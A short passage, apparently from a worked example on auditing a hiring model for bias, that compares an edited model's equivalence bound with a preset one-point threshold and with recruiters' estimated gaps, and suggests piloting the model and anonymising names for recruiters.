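The edited model is the best choice if it still identifies good applicants. Suppose the employer decided before the audit that the smallest gap that would matter was one point. The edited model's equivalence bound is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.35, or about 0.9 points, which is below that limit. The employer should then try the model on a random share of applications and compare the final decisions with the recruiters'.

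If the edited model failed the quality test, keeping the recruiters would not solve the problem, because their estimated gap is the largest of the three. The employer could hide names from the recruiters and measure their gap again.
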